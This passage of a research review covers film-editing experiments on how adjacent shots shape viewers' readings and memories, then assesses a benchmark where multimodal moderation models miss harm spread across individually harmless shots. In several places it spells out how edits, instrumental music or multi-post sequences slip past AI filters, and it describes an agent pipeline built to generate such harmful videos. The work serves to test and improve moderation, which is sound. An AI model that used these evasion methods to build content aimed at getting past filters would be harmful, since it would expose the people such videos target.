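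Mullennix and colleagues, by contrast, removed most of what makes a sequence feel like film. Forty-four students looked at a photograph, rated how much they liked it, and then judged the emotion in a photograph of a blank face looking straight at them. On average, they named the emotion about ten seconds after starting the first rating. Each student judged the same 18 faces three times, once after a pleasant photograph, once after an unpleasant one and once after a neutral one.

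Unpleasant photographs increased the number of faces that students called sad from 2.5 to 3.55 out of 18 and reduced the number called happy from 1.86 to 1.14. Pleasant photographs raised the number called happy to 2.30, which was not significantly above the neutral condition. Valence ratings fell by about half a point on a nine-point scale after unpleasant photographs and didn't rise after pleasant ones. Arousal ratings also fell slightly after unpleasant photographs, the opposite of what was expected. Mullennix and colleagues speculate that a blank face looks calm by contrast with something shocking.

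The experimenters conclude that the effect occurs even without any explicit connection between the two pictures, but their instructions weaken this claim somewhat. They told students that the people in the portraits had been looking at things that provoked emotional reactions. They did not say that these things were the photographs in the experiment, but students could easily have assumed so.

Szaszkó and Loebus (2026), in *Context shapes evaluation of emotional valence, not emotional categorization*, took the separation of face and scene further. Thirty-two psychology students at the University of Vienna each completed 486 trials, in these steps:

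1. The student looked at a positive, neutral or negative photograph for at least two seconds.
2. The student rated the photograph from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive).
3. A two-second video of a blank face, looking directly into the camera, played in a loop.
4. The student rated the face on the same scale and chose happy, sad, neutral, fearful or disgusted as its emotion.

Nothing in the instructions implied that the photograph and the face were connected. Each of the 18 faces appeared 27 times, nine times with each kind of photograph, so differences between the faces could not explain any difference between conditions. Szaszkó and Loebus later dropped two faces because students had called them emotional more often than neutral.

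The photographs worked as intended, with average ratings of 5.74 for the positive ones, 4.51 for the neutral ones and 2.96 for the negative ones. Average ratings of the faces varied by only 0.11 points, from 3.98 after positive photographs to 3.93 after neutral ones and 3.87 after negative ones.

Szaszkó and Loebus express the shifts as Cohen's d, the difference between two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings. Compared with neutral photographs, d was 0.05 for positive ones and −0.08 for negative ones. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of −0.08 means that a randomly chosen rating after a negative photograph is lower than one after a neutral photograph about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Shifts this small were statistically significant only because the students supplied thousands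 of ratings.

The photographs had no detectable effect on which emotion the students named. This is consistent with the ratings, because a drop from 3.93 to 3.87 means a face seemed only slightly less pleasant, which is little reason to call it sad instead of neutral. The faces also weren't perfectly blank. Students named an emotion 29 per cent of the time even after neutral photographs, and this background noise could have hidden a small effect.

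Szaszkó and Loebus call their experiment a boundary test instead of a full replication because they deliberately left out the cues that make viewers treat two shots as one event. The face looks at the viewer, not the scene, the backgrounds don't match, no earlier shot introduces the person, and a rating task interrupts the sequence. This let them test how much of the effect remains with the pairing alone. They suggest that continuity may be what makes viewers see a definite emotion instead of forming a vague impression. But they had no group that saw the same faces and photographs edited as continuous film, so that explanation depends on comparisons with other laboratories' experiments, which differ in many other ways.

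### Why the results differ

To make the valence results comparable, the table gives each one as the change from the neutral condition, expressed as a percentage of the full length of the rating scale.

| Experiment | People | How the face and scene were presented | Negative scene | Positive scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, laptop | 59 | Film, gaze beside the camera, matched background, direct cuts | −26% | +10% |
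| Cao and colleagues, scanner | 31 | Same films with gaps between shots | −17% | +13% |
| Calbi and colleagues, 2017 | 28 | Film scenes, zoomed photographs of faces looking aside, direct cuts | −16% | +7% (not significant) |
| Calbi and colleagues, 2019 | 18 | Same kind of sequence, many more trials | −12% | +6% |
| Mullennix and colleagues | 44 | Still photographs, direct gaze, rating task between them | −6% | −1% (not significant) |
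| Szaszkó and Loebus | 32 | Still scenes, moving faces, direct gaze, rating task between them | −1% | +1% |

The experiments in which the person seems to be looking at the scene all show larger shifts than the two in which the person looks at the viewer. This is the best evidence that gaze and continuity matter, but it comes only from comparing separate experiments, and people use a three-step scale differently from a nine-step one. For example, Cao and colleagues' films produced a larger relative shift on the short laptop scale than on the long scanner scale, although the gaps in the scanner may account for some of the difference.

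The table gives less support to other explanations. Matched backgrounds don't seem essential, since Calbi's unmatched photographs produced almost the same results for frightening scenes as Cao's films did in the scanner. A direct cut doesn't seem essential either, since the scanner version had gaps of several seconds. Perhaps viewers need only one or two strong cues to connect the shots, and seeing the same person before and after the scene may be enough.

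Szaszkó and Loebus used moving faces and found a smaller effect than Mullennix and colleagues did with stills. The strength of the scenes is a more likely explanation than movement in the face. On seven-point scales, Mullennix's pleasant and unpleasant photographs were 4.5 points apart in how much students liked them, while Szaszkó and Loebus's, which avoided explicit violence and other disturbing images, were 2.8 points apart in how positive they seemed. Liking and positivity aren't quite the same thing, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the milder photographs had less effect on how viewers read the faces.

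The choice of answers offered also affects the results. Most students in Prince and Hensley's experiment chose "no emotion" when they could, and those in Vienna usually chose "neutral". Calbi's volunteers had no such option, so they had to name an emotion even if they leaned towards it only slightly. Students in Mullennix's experiment could choose "neutral" but did so only 39 per cent of the time, perhaps because they had heard that the people in the portraits were reacting to something.

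Viewers who see only one trial come to the sequence fresh, as an audience does, but the experimenters need a great many of them. With hundreds of trials each, a few dozen viewers are enough to detect a tiny shift in how they read the face, but they have time to work out the purpose of the experiment or get bored. Nobody has yet shown one well-made sequence to each of several thousand people, which would keep viewers fresh and still detect a tiny shift.

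### What strengthens the effect

Baranowski and Hecht list eight conditions, taken from the film scholar Per Persson, that should make viewers more likely to connect a face with a scene. The person doesn't look into the camera. The scene appears between two shots of the person, is seen from the person's viewpoint or an onlooker's, and has matching surroundings. The person changes behaviour just before the first cut and reacts after the second. The sound continues across all three shots, and viewers already know where the person and the object are in relation to each other.

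These are sensible rules of film-making, but researchers have tested several at once, so nobody knows how much each one adds. One of them also makes the effect harder to measure, because when the person visibly reacts, some of the emotion comes from the actor. An editor who wants to mislead doesn't need a blank face and can choose a close-up in which the person happens to frown.

Scenes that arouse strong feeling, especially unpleasant scenes, also seem to have a stronger effect on how viewers read the face. In the table, the negative scene has the larger effect in every experiment except the Vienna one, where both effects are close to zero. Desire is the main exception among pleasant subjects.

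Music, like surrounding shots, can change how viewers read a face. Baranowski and Hecht showed 30 students clips of an actor looking at a computer screen, then 15 seconds of an ordinary scene, such as a woman shopping for groceries, then the actor again. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated the actors' happiness at an average of 1.74 with happy music, 1.47 with none and 1.19 with sad music. The music was instrumental, so a filter that checks the soundtrack by transcribing speech would find nothing in it. But the actors' real expressions had a larger effect, as Murray Smith would expect. Happy faces averaged 2.35 and blank ones 0.96.

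### From a feeling to an accusation

Some harmful edits depend on the inference that these experiments measure. An editor could place a shot of a woman sunbathing between two close-ups of a named politician's blank face, and viewers might see lust in his expression. Barratt and colleagues' results for desire make that plausible. Such an edit would do combination harm. Like Kuleshov's demonstration, these experiments provide no direct evidence about order-dependent harm.

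The results don't apply to every misleading reaction shot. Suppose the editor cuts from mourners at a funeral to the same blank close-up to make the politician seem callous. In the experiments, the face tended to take on the mood of the scene, so viewers might think he is grieving. They might also see indifference, particularly if they already dislike him, but the studies didn't test this because their actors were strangers about whom viewers had no opinion.

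The experiments on faces show that people use one shot to interpret another, at least when the shots seem connected. An accusation such as P then W requires a different kind of inference, about an unseen event and who is to blame for it. Viewers in the experiments weren't asked who had done what, whether they believed it, or whether they thought worse of a group afterwards, and the experiments didn't measure hatred or incitement.

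The experiments also do not show how strong the effect is in an ordinary online video. Most of the sequences were silent, and the experimenters told viewers to watch the face and asked about it within seconds. Real videos have captions, voices and familiar people, any of which could strengthen the suggestion or override it. Scrolling viewers may also barely notice the face.

Viewers may have been guessing what the experimenter wanted, but that matters less here than it does in psychology. Mullennix and colleagues remark that a film's effect may not depend on whether viewers see an emotion in the face or merely work out that the director wanted them to. Platforms can disregard the difference for a similar reason, since a video that viewers understand as an accusation is an accusation even if some of them reject it. But to find out how many people understand P then W as an accusation, researchers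 would have to ask them what happened to the window.

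## Experiments on shot order, missing events and viewing experience

Viewers who see P then W will blame the man only if they assume the events happened in the order shown and infer a throw that no shot shows. Psychologists have studied both inferences, but few experiments have varied the order of shots, and most of those changed something else at the same time. There is more research on how viewers fill in missing events, and it is better controlled.

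### Studies often cited for order

*Experimente zum Kuleshov-Effekt* (Wulff, 1990), a critical review of the early experiments, points out that people use the term "Kuleshov effect" for two different claims. One is that a shot's meaning changes with the shots around it. The other is that meaning changes when the same shots appear in a different order. It is easy to mistake evidence of the first for evidence of the second.

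In a 1951 experiment, Herman Goldberg made two four-shot films that both started with a small boy on a tricycle and ended with a screaming woman. In the first film, the middle shots showed a foot pressing a car's brake pedal and a motionless car wheel. In the second, the boy stopped and put a doll on his head, and a man laughed. Viewers saw more fear in the woman in the first film. Goldberg replaced the middle shots rather than reordering them, though Ildirar and Ewing cite the experiment as evidence that the order of shots matters.

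His first film is more useful as an example of a missing event. No shot shows the car hitting the boy, but viewers can infer an accident from the pedal, the wheel and the scream. In the second film, nothing explains the scream. Wulff therefore doubts that "less fear" describes what viewers saw in it. They may just not have understood the last shot.

Two studies from the University of Iowa come closer to testing order. In 1958, John Kuiper showed a man's neutral face after a shot of a friendly girl in a bathing suit, a running child or a man being hit by a car. In 1966, J. M. Foley used much of the same footage but put the face first, and replaced the car accident with a man standing beside a burning tanker. In both studies, the other shot affected how viewers judged the face, so a later shot can change the meaning of an earlier one.

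Foley also found differences between the two orders. But Kuiper's films had an extra shot of the man looking out of frame, so order wasn't the only thing that changed. Wulff suggests that film convention explains the differences. Viewers search a face for feeling when it follows an object, because a shot in that position usually shows a reaction. When the face comes first, they mainly learn that the person is looking at something.

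John Isenhour's 1975 review, *The effects of context and order in film editing*, draws on the same small group of experiments. It also discusses the hypothesis that some shots have a strong meaning of their own, which dominates a weaker neighbour whichever comes first. Order would matter less for such shots. If a broken window is one of them, viewers might suspect the man in both P then W and W then P.

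John Gregory's 1961 dissertation was the most ambitious of the early studies. He filmed two men and a woman in a living room and cut the footage into three films. He meant the first to show a family's quiet evening, the second to show criminals waiting for a pay-off, and the third to set the two men against the woman. Viewers' answers, including those about who was doing what, mostly matched his intentions. A close-up of hands playing solitaire represented one of the men's hands in the first film and the woman's in the third. The player also cheats in the first film, so which character appears to be cheating depends only on the cutting.

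Gregory's films differed in which shots he used and how long he held them, so they can't isolate the effect of order. He also observed that viewers could connect a person with an activity whichever appeared first. An edit that implies in this way that someone cheated would cause harm through the combination of shots rather than their order.

Wulff gives a similar example from a German ice-cream advertisement that exists in two versions. Both show a man hurrying up some steps with a child on his shoulders. One cuts between this shot and an angry market woman, so the man seems to be running away with stolen ice cream. In the other, an ice-cream cart rolls downhill out of control, and he seems to be escaping from it. This is Wulff's own reading, not an experimental result, but it shows that very little footage can make someone look guilty.

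### Studies that kept the footage and changed the order

The clearest test of shot order is *Showing Seeing in Film* (Cumming, Greenberg and colleagues, 2021), which studied when viewers take a shot to show what a character sees. The researchers noticed by accident that order mattered while editing together a shot of a woman glancing off screen and a shot of a chessboard. When the glance came first, viewers seemed to see the board through her eyes, so she was playing white, but when the board came first, she seemed to be sitting on the far side, playing black.

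They tested this on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. When the glance came first, the estimated probability that a viewer would see the board through the woman's eyes was 0.74, with a credible interval (a range of plausible values) from 0.64 to 0.83. When the board came first, it was 0.37 (0.27 to 0.47). The second version was the first clip in reverse, so the difference must come from the order of the images, not their content.

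Cumming, Greenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Point of View and Incremental Interpretation in Film*, explain the effect by the way viewers build up a scene:

1. The first shot establishes a camera position and perhaps a character.
2. Viewers relate the camera position of each new shot to something they have already seen.
3. If the woman comes first, viewers can place the next camera position at her eyes.
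4. If the board comes first, they have no character to attach it to, so they would have to leave its viewpoint undecided until she appears.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the effect is narrow. The experimenters acknowledge that they can't claim a general effect because they used a single clip. The difference also shrank considerably when they slowed the footage so that the glance lasted five seconds instead of about two, and they don't try to explain why.

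The chessboard experiment shows that shot order can change what viewers believe about a scene, but it doesn't test whether they think the first shot shows the earlier event. Cumming and colleagues assume that they do, calling it "extremely natural" to read each new shot within a scene as moving the story forward in time. The accusation in P then W depends on this assumption. The assumption is probably right, since most films are cut that way, but flashbacks show that viewers can override it.

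Changing the order doesn't always have much effect. Two of the three studies in *Multimodal cohesion and viewers' comprehension of scene transitions in film* (2024) used Christopher Nolan's thriller *Memento*. In the second, rearranging scenes from the film's opening made little difference to viewers' comprehension. The researchers suspect this was because the opening scenes of such a puzzle film are only loosely connected anyway.

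In a 1972 experiment, the psychologist Michel Denis rearranged the shots of a film more and more thoroughly. The sequence gradually stopped making sense as a whole, though viewers could still recall its contents fairly well. Wulff thinks that only two or three shots make sense in almost any order. If so, swapping P and W would give viewers a different but still coherent story.

There is little evidence on the effect of shot order, because none of these experiments showed viewers the same harmless shots in two orders and asked whom they blamed for an unseen act.

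### Remembering a moment that was cut out

The best evidence about implied events comes from research on event completion, in which viewers report seeing a moment that the video left out. In *Event completion*, Strickland and Keil (2011) showed 58 adults short videos of people kicking, throwing or hitting something. They removed the moment of contact or release from half of the videos, about a third of a second of footage on average. Cuts between camera angles helped hide the gap.

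The participants saw one of three kinds of video. In the first, the ball or other object then flew off as expected. In the second, something irrelevant followed, such as a person walking. The third showed the first video's four or five segments in reverse order. After each video, participants looked at still pictures and said whether each had appeared in it.

Participants wrongly said they had seen the missing moment 74 per cent of the time when the flight followed, 51 per cent with the irrelevant ending and 47 per cent with the reversed segments. The three groups made similar numbers of mistakes about other pictures, so those who saw the flight weren't just more inclined to answer "yes". The false reports were common even when the critical picture appeared about a second after the video ended.

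The reversed videos are some of the best evidence that order matters, because they used the same footage. A second experiment with new videos gave almost the same difference, 55 per cent against 27. But reversing several segments breaks up the action, whereas P and W make a coherent story in either order. The result shows that viewers need a sensible order to fill in a missing moment, but it doesn't show that two sensible orders produce different false memories.

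Kominsky, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations*, ran larger experiments to find out what triggers the effect. They used unfamiliar animated contraptions, such as a bar that strikes a ball towards cylinders, so participants couldn't rely on memories of football or basketball. The 206 participants made false reports as often as those in the original study. Another group saw the strike followed by an irrelevant ending and recognized the strike 82 per cent of the time, which shows that the ending hadn't simply disrupted their memory.

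The second experiment, with 272 people, separated the ball's flight from its effects. Some participants saw a cylinder fall over but never saw the ball after the cut. Others saw the ball fly past while the cylinders moved up and down for no apparent reason. The table shows the average rate at which participants wrongly reported seeing the missing moment.

| Experiment | What followed the missing moment | False reports |
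|---|---|---|
| Strickland and Keil, first | Object's flight | 74% |
| | Irrelevant footage | 51% |
| | Same footage as the first row, with segments reversed | 47% |
| Kominsky and colleagues, first | Ball's flight and its effect | 71% |
| | Irrelevant event, no ball | 38% |
| Kominsky and colleagues, second | Ball's flight and its effect | 63% |
| | Ball's flight, unrelated event | 67% |
| | Effect only, no ball | 36% |
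| | Unrelated event, no ball | 40% |

Seeing the ball in flight made participants more likely to accept the missing moment as part of their video. Participants who saw the cylinder fall without the ball accepted that moment about as often as they accepted other pictures that hadn't been in their video.

This limits what event completion can explain about harm by omission. The running example shows a man and a broken window but no stone in the air. Given these results, viewers who see P then W might well conclude that the man threw something, but they probably wouldn't remember seeing him throw it. The same applies to the dog lead and the spade, which are traces of an event with no visible movement to connect them.

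It also casts doubt on an example in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. The magazine's report on Strickland and Keil's work describes a witness who sees a man with a gun and then a person falling, and falsely remembers seeing him pull the trigger. That might happen, but nobody can see a bullet in flight, so the example lacks the cue that mattered in the animations.

An editor could supply the cue by putting a shot of a flying stone between P and W. That shot could come from an unrelated source and still complete a false accusation if the movement carries on smoothly. In their third experiment, Kominsky and colleagues used films of real people, and in some of them the object changed at the cut, for instance from a dart to a ball of paper. Participants usually noticed the change, but it didn't reliably reduce their false reports of seeing the throw. Skipping about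 a second of the object's flight reduced those reports from 78 to 68 per cent.

### Filling in a gap despite looking for it

Viewers in these experiments didn't know that anything would be missing, so they might have worked out the answer only when they saw the test pictures. Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019) removed that possibility in *Filling the gap despite full attention*. They told 64 students that some clips from a professional football match would lack the moment when a player kicked or released the ball. In one version of the task, students had to press a key as soon as they saw that moment. The missing part lasted 160 milliseconds.

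Students still reported seeing missing kicks more often when the next shot showed the ball in flight than when it showed something unrelated, such as players preparing for a free kick. They detected real kicks equally well in both cases. Earlier work by the same researchers had found event completion among elite referees, players and novices, so expertise doesn't seem to prevent it.

Papenmeier and colleagues then tested whether viewers predict the kick before the cut or infer it afterwards. In half of the trials, they replaced the second shot with a blank white screen. Viewers who had already predicted the kick should still report seeing it, but false reports rose only when the second shot showed the ball in flight. The researchers conclude that viewers infer the missing kick from the next shot.

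Viewers who see P and then W probably do something similar. They have no reason to accuse the man while P is on screen, and do so only when W leads them to reinterpret P. A filter that checks live video would therefore have to reassess earlier footage as new shots arrive.

These experiments dealt with physical actions whose missing part was obvious and morally neutral. Viewers didn't have to choose between an innocent explanation and a guilty one. The results support the general idea that people mentally fill in events a video doesn't show, but they can't be used to estimate how many people would fill in a crime.

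### First-time viewers in Turkey

Connecting shots feels automatic to people who grew up with film and television. To test whether it is learned, Ildirar and Ewing recruited 20 people aged 58 to 72 who had never watched either. The participants lived in the mountains south of Isparta, in isolated houses that had only recently gained electricity. Many imagined television as a "visual radio" that showed pictures of the people speaking. A comparison group of 20 came from a similar rural background but had watched television.

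The researchers visited participants at home and showed them silent, black-and-white, eight-second clips on a laptop. Each clip began with a man with a neutral face looking into the camera, followed by a plate of soup, a gravestone or a little girl. Participants described what they had seen and said how the man felt. If they didn't mention a connection, the researchers asked questions such as where the gravestone was.

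None of the first-time viewers placed the man and the object in the same scene, while all of the experienced viewers did. A typical first-time viewer described a man who looked at them and disappeared, and then a separate object. When the researchers asked where the plate was, some said it "should be in the kitchen". They said they couldn't know what the man was feeling.

Among the experienced viewers, 55 per cent said the man at the gravestone looked sad or sorry. Another 35 per cent said he was praying or observing a minute's silence, which may imply sadness too. The soup and the girl produced no clear Kuleshov effect, though viewers still invented reasons for what they saw. For example, 45 per cent thought the man with the soup was waiting for someone before he ate.

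A quarter of the experienced viewers also connected the clip of the girl with the previous video, the gravestone clip, and suggested that the man was trying to get over a death. A filter that judges each upload separately would miss an accusation built up this way across several posts.

The researchers also showed clips in which the man's expression matched the object. First-time viewers recognized his sadness and happiness but still didn't think he was in the same place as the gravestone or the girl. About the gravestone clip, they said he was sorry for his loss, but they thought he was "here", looking at them, and that the gravestone was gone. They had linked the two shots by meaning but not in space. The comparison between rats and families also needs only a link in meaning, so a viewer could grasp it without any sense of continuity.

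After the first three first-time viewers failed to connect any shots, the researchers added a clip of an old woman looking down, followed by soup on a low floor table. First-time viewers did connect these shots, saying that the woman was sitting at the table and waiting. One woman explained that she was afraid her husband wouldn't like the meal. Ildirar and Ewing attribute this to the downward gaze, and earlier work with first-time viewers found a similar effect with a shot of a woman lowering her head and a shot of a pair of shoes. But the meal was also laid out the way the participants laid out their own, so familiarity may have helped.

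Each group had only 20 people, but a difference between none and all is far too large to be due to chance. The comparison group was about four and a half years younger on average and somewhat better off, but neither difference seems likely to explain such a gap. A more serious problem is that first-time viewers sometimes misread the pictures, mistaking the plate for a large pot or even a well, so some of their difficulty may have come from close-ups rather than cuts.

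Other research suggests that the ability to connect shots depends on the material. Ildirar and Ewing mention a 1988 study by Renee Hobbs and colleagues, in which editing didn't affect how well first-time viewers understood a film. Later studies found that familiar actions and clear dialogue help these viewers connect shots. Linking shots therefore seems to be partly learned. People can follow another person's gaze without any experience of film, but apparently have to learn that two unrelated pictures in a row are meant to belong together.

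### Comparing first-time viewers with filters

Like a frame classifier, the first-time viewers recognized much of what each shot contained without relating it to the next. But they remembered that the man appeared before the gravestone, and a downward gaze helped them connect the woman with the soup. They could presumably also learn to connect shots by watching television. A frame classifier that keeps only the highest score can't do any of these things, however much training data it has.

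A multimodal model that receives its frames together and in sequence is a closer match to a first-time viewer. It has both shots available and could connect them, but may not do so unless something in the pictures prompts it. If the comparison holds, such a model should do better when a person's gaze or a continuing movement links the shots than when viewers have to infer the connection. Researchers could test this by making two versions of the same accusation, one with the man looking towards the window and the other with him looking into the camera.

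## Tests of models on videos whose parts are harmless

Wang and colleagues seem to have come closest to testing models on videos like P then W. They built a large collection of videos that fit their definition of distributed implicit harm and asked more than 30 multimodal models whether each video was harmful. Every model detected less than 45 per cent of the harmful videos, whereas people who watched whole videos recognized nearly all of them.

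### Making and checking the videos

Researchers usually gather harmful videos with keyword searches and image filters, which overlook videos that have no harmful part. Wang and colleagues therefore generated most of theirs with a chain of AI agents, each responsible for one step:

1. A planner invents a story for a given category of harm and divides it into scenes that should each be harmless.
2. A second agent judges each planned scene alone and returns any harmful one to the planner, with reasons, for rewriting.
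3. A third agent checks that the scenes together convey the intended harm.
4. A director turns the approved plan into instructions for a video generator, including camera movements, transitions and timing.
5. An analyst writes an explanation of why each scene is harmless and how the whole becomes harmful.

The same chain produced harmless videos for comparison. The planner put sensitive material from the same categories into a story that was harmless overall, and the third agent accepted only plans that stayed harmless. A model that flags everything touching on race or violence would therefore raise many false alarms. But the harmless videos have different stories from the harmful ones, so the two sets are not matched pairs that differ only in shot order, like P then W and W then P.

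The finished dataset has 9,725 videos. In 6,742 of them, a story unfolds across successive scenes and its meaning comes from the pictures alone. In the other 2,983, the meaning is split between pictures and sound. The videos cover eight categories. Discrimination is the largest, with about a fifth of the videos, and the others include political content, misinformation, violence and risky activities.

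The agents checked plans, but a video generator can add or lose details when it carries out a plan, so human reviewers checked every finished video against the definition and the written explanation. They discarded 4.75 per cent, or roughly 485 of 10,200, which is a low rate for such a demanding definition. Reviewers knew from the explanation what harm to look for, which may have made them lenient.

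Wang and colleagues also collected 300 real videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram and used them only for testing. Of these, 178 are harmful, with the harm spread across shots in 128 and split between pictures and sound in 50. The other 122 are harmless videos on similar topics. The paper illustrates two of the harmful videos, both from TikTok and racist in meaning.

The team checked by hand that each harmful video fitted the definition. A hand-picked set like this can't show how common such videos are. Its videos may also be harder to detect than harmful uploads in general, because a video that is still online has probably passed the platform's own filter.

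### What people noticed

Wang and colleagues recruited 20 participants and chose 144 videos from the synthetic and real sets to test whether people see the harm without being told about it. One group watched the whole videos, while the other saw only the separate parts in shuffled order. Both groups said whether the video contained any harmful content. The table gives the percentage of "harmful" answers.

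| Videos | Seen whole | Seen in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, across shots: harmful | 96.25% | 2.50% |
| Synthetic, across shots: harmless | 3.13% | 2.50% |
| Synthetic, pictures and sound: harmful | 98.13% | 4.38% |
| Synthetic, pictures and sound: harmless | 5.00% | 3.75% |
| Real: harmful | 93.75% | 6.25% |
| Real: harmless | 6.25% | 5.00% |

People labeled the parts of harmful videos as harmful about as rarely as the parts of harmless ones, so the videos seem to fit the definition. The result was almost the same for real and synthetic videos, so the effect is unlikely to come from a quirk of generated footage.

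Only twenty people took part, though, and they knew from the question what to look for. Someone scrolling through a feed might notice the implication less often, so the 96 per cent figure is not an estimate of how many ordinary viewers would take offence. This matters little for the comparison with models, which were also asked directly.

### How often models detected the harm

Wang and colleagues gave the models two kinds of prompt. One asked only for a moderation decision, and the other added a written policy defining the categories of harm. The table covers videos that spread the harm across shots. Qwen3-VL, MiniCPM-V and Qwen3.5 are open models, which anyone can download and run. The false-alarm rates are upper limits, because a "harmless" verdict counted as correct only if the model's reasoning was also right.

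| Model and videos | Detected, no policy | Detected, with policy | False alarms, no policy | False alarms, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic videos** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.9% | 44.3% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.2% | 14.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 38.3% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 12.1% | 21.6% | 0% | 0.5% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 13.9% | 31.4% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
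| **Real videos** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.8% | 35.2% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 18.8% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.2% | 16.4% | 0.8% | 0% |

Almost all the errors were harmful videos judged harmless. GPT-5.4 called every harmless synthetic video harmless, but it missed about six in seven of the harmful ones even with the policy. That figure may include some videos it flagged for the wrong reason.

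The scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude in each category exactly fit a sample of 840 harmful videos, but Gemini's do not. Wang and colleagues therefore probably tested Gemini on a different sample, so a gap of two or three points between Gemini and Claude means little.

The policy helped some models far more than others, and the gains varied by subject. On political videos, Gemini's detection rate rose from 3.9 to 54.0 per cent and Claude's from 21.7 to 60.8 per cent. The videos were the same under both prompts, so these models must have been able to connect at least some of the scenes. Without the policy, they may have understood the message but not considered it a violation, or they may not have looked for a message at all. Some of the failures therefore come from what models count as harmful, and a platform can reduce them by writing a clearer policy.

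Even with the policy, the models missed most videos in the discrimination category, which P then W would belong to. Gemini detected 31.4 per cent of them, Claude 20.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 4.7 per cent. All three models did much better on risky activities, detecting between a third and a half of the videos even without a policy.

Model size was a poor guide to performance. Wang and colleagues say that larger models in a family generally do somewhat better. Without a policy, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL detected 15.1 per cent and the 7-billion version 8.8 per cent, but with the policy the smaller version detected more, at 18.7 per cent compared with 16.5. InternVL3-78B, one of the largest open models tested, detected under 2 per cent with either prompt.

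Sound didn't make the task easier. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 15.9 per cent of the synthetic videos that divide harm between pictures and sound without a policy, and 36.4 per cent with one. Qwen3-Omni-30B, an open model that also processes sound, detected 12.8 per cent without a policy and 22.1 per cent with one.

### Results on real videos

The real videos better represent what a platform would face, but there are few of them. Gemini's 32.8 per cent detection rate comes from 42 of 128 videos, so the true rate could plausibly be between 25 and 41 per cent. GPT-5.4 detected 16 of the 128 without a policy and 24 with one. On the 50 real videos that use sound, Gemini detected 9 without the policy and 18 with it, while Qwen3-Omni detected 12 without it and 15 with it.

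The overall failure was similar on real and synthetic videos, and Wang and colleagues say the two sets of results closely mirror each other, but the details differ. Without a policy, Gemini detected nearly twice the share of real videos as of synthetic ones. Adding the policy more than doubled its score on the synthetic set but hardly changed its score on the real one, possibly because the policy and the synthetic videos were built around the same categories, which real videos fit less neatly.

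The low false-alarm rates are uncertain, because even a model that wrongly flags none of 122 harmless videos could have a true rate of up to 2.4 per cent. At the rates in the table, if one upload in a thousand carried this kind of harm, Gemini with the policy could flag as many as 46 harmless videos for each harmful one it caught. A platform would probably have to use such a model to choose videos for human review, not to remove them automatically.

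### Whether models miss the parts or the connection

A model might fail because it never receives the relevant images or because it doesn't connect them. To find out which, Wang and colleagues varied the number of frames and the resolution of the videos they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Accuracy rose sharply from two frames to eight and then levelled off. Resolution ranged from 240p to 1080p, with no gain above 480p. The researchers conclude that the models perceive the parts well enough but fail at reasoning about how the parts relate.

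The resolution test also rules out blurred pictures as the main cause on these short videos. But neither test shows that the models recognised what mattered in each frame. If a model received a sharp image of the man in P but didn't recognise that he was looking towards the shop, more frames and more pixels might not help, and both curves would still be flat. A more direct test would give the model an accurate written description of each shot. If detection then rose, perception would be part of the problem.

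Wang and colleagues also report that the strongest models often judge each part correctly in isolation. But the correct answer for every part is "harmless", so a model that hardly ever calls anything harmful will get the parts right even if it doesn't understand them.

Pictures paired with text provide better evidence. *VLSU*, a benchmark of 8,187 pairs based on real images, includes cases where the picture and the text have to be read together. Eleven models were over 90 per cent accurate when either the picture or the text was clearly unsafe alone, but only 20 to 55 per cent accurate when the answer depended on both. In 34 per cent of the errors on joint judgements, the model had classified the picture and the text correctly when judging them separately.

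That supports the idea that combining parts is a separate difficulty, but in the other 66 per cent of errors the model had misjudged the picture, the text or both. If video is similar, better recognition of individual shots would still prevent many mistakes. Prompting models to relate the parts step by step raised their scores, which gives some further support to Wang and colleagues' explanation, but the gain was not enough to solve the problem.

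### What counted as a correct answer

Wang and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to grade both the verdicts and the reasoning. A correct verdict with a wrong reason earned no credit, so the models may have flagged more harmful videos than the detection figures show. For example, a model that flagged P then W because it thought the video showed vandalism would fail, even though a platform would still send the video to a reviewer. The main results don't report the verdicts separately, so it isn't clear how much this rule lowered the scores.

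Strict marking makes sense because a model that flags P then W for vandalism would presumably also flag W then P, so it hasn't detected the accusation. But a video can have more than one reasonable interpretation, and a marker that compares answers with a single official explanation may reject a valid answer.

Gemini 3 Flash marked the answers and was also one of the models tested. It took the test on pictures and sound and got the highest scores Wang and colleagues list for that test, 22.0 per cent without a policy and 38.9 per cent with one. Its small lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro deserves little weight because it marked its own answers.

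A model may rate the harmful videos as more suspicious than the harmless ones but still label nearly all of the harmful ones "harmless" because its threshold for answering "harmful" is high. Yes-or-no verdicts can't reveal this. With numerical scores, researchers could lower the threshold and see how many more harmful videos the model catches for each extra false alarm. Wang and colleagues report only one detection rate and one false-alarm rate for each prompt. The policy did more than lower the threshold, at least for Gemini and MiniCPM-V, because it raised their detection rates on the synthetic videos while reducing their false alarms.

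Most of the videos also come from plans that a language model made from a list of categories. These plans may not include the local jokes, familiar faces and current events that people use to insinuate things in hateful videos. The 128 real videos partly address this problem, but they are too few to show which kinds of insinuation models miss.

Some of the researchers work on Kling, a video generator made by Kuaishou. Kuaishou also runs the short-video platform for which Lu and colleagues developed the KuaiMod filter, so it has a commercial interest in moderation and more experience with it than most universities. Nothing in the results suggests bias, but the model families that Wang and colleagues list don't include KuaiMod, SafeWatch or TikTok's cascade. The results describe general-purpose models given a moderation prompt. A platform's filter could do better because it also uses titles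 and comments, or worse because it runs a model that needs less computing power.

### Missed combinations, with order untested

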